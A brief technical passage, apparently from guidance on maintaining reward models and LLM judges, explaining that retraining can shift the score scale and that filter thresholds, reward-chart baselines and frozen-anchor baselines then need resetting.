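Retraining may also shift the whole scale of scores, since the usual training objective fixes only the differences between them. A data filter that keeps answers scoring above 2.0 could start keeping far more or far fewer, even if every ranking stayed the same. After a repair, the team has to reset such thresholds and start a new baseline for the reward chart. Repairing an LLM judge may also set off the alarm on the frozen anchors. Once the retest has confirmed that the change was the intended one, the team has to reset the anchors' baseline too.
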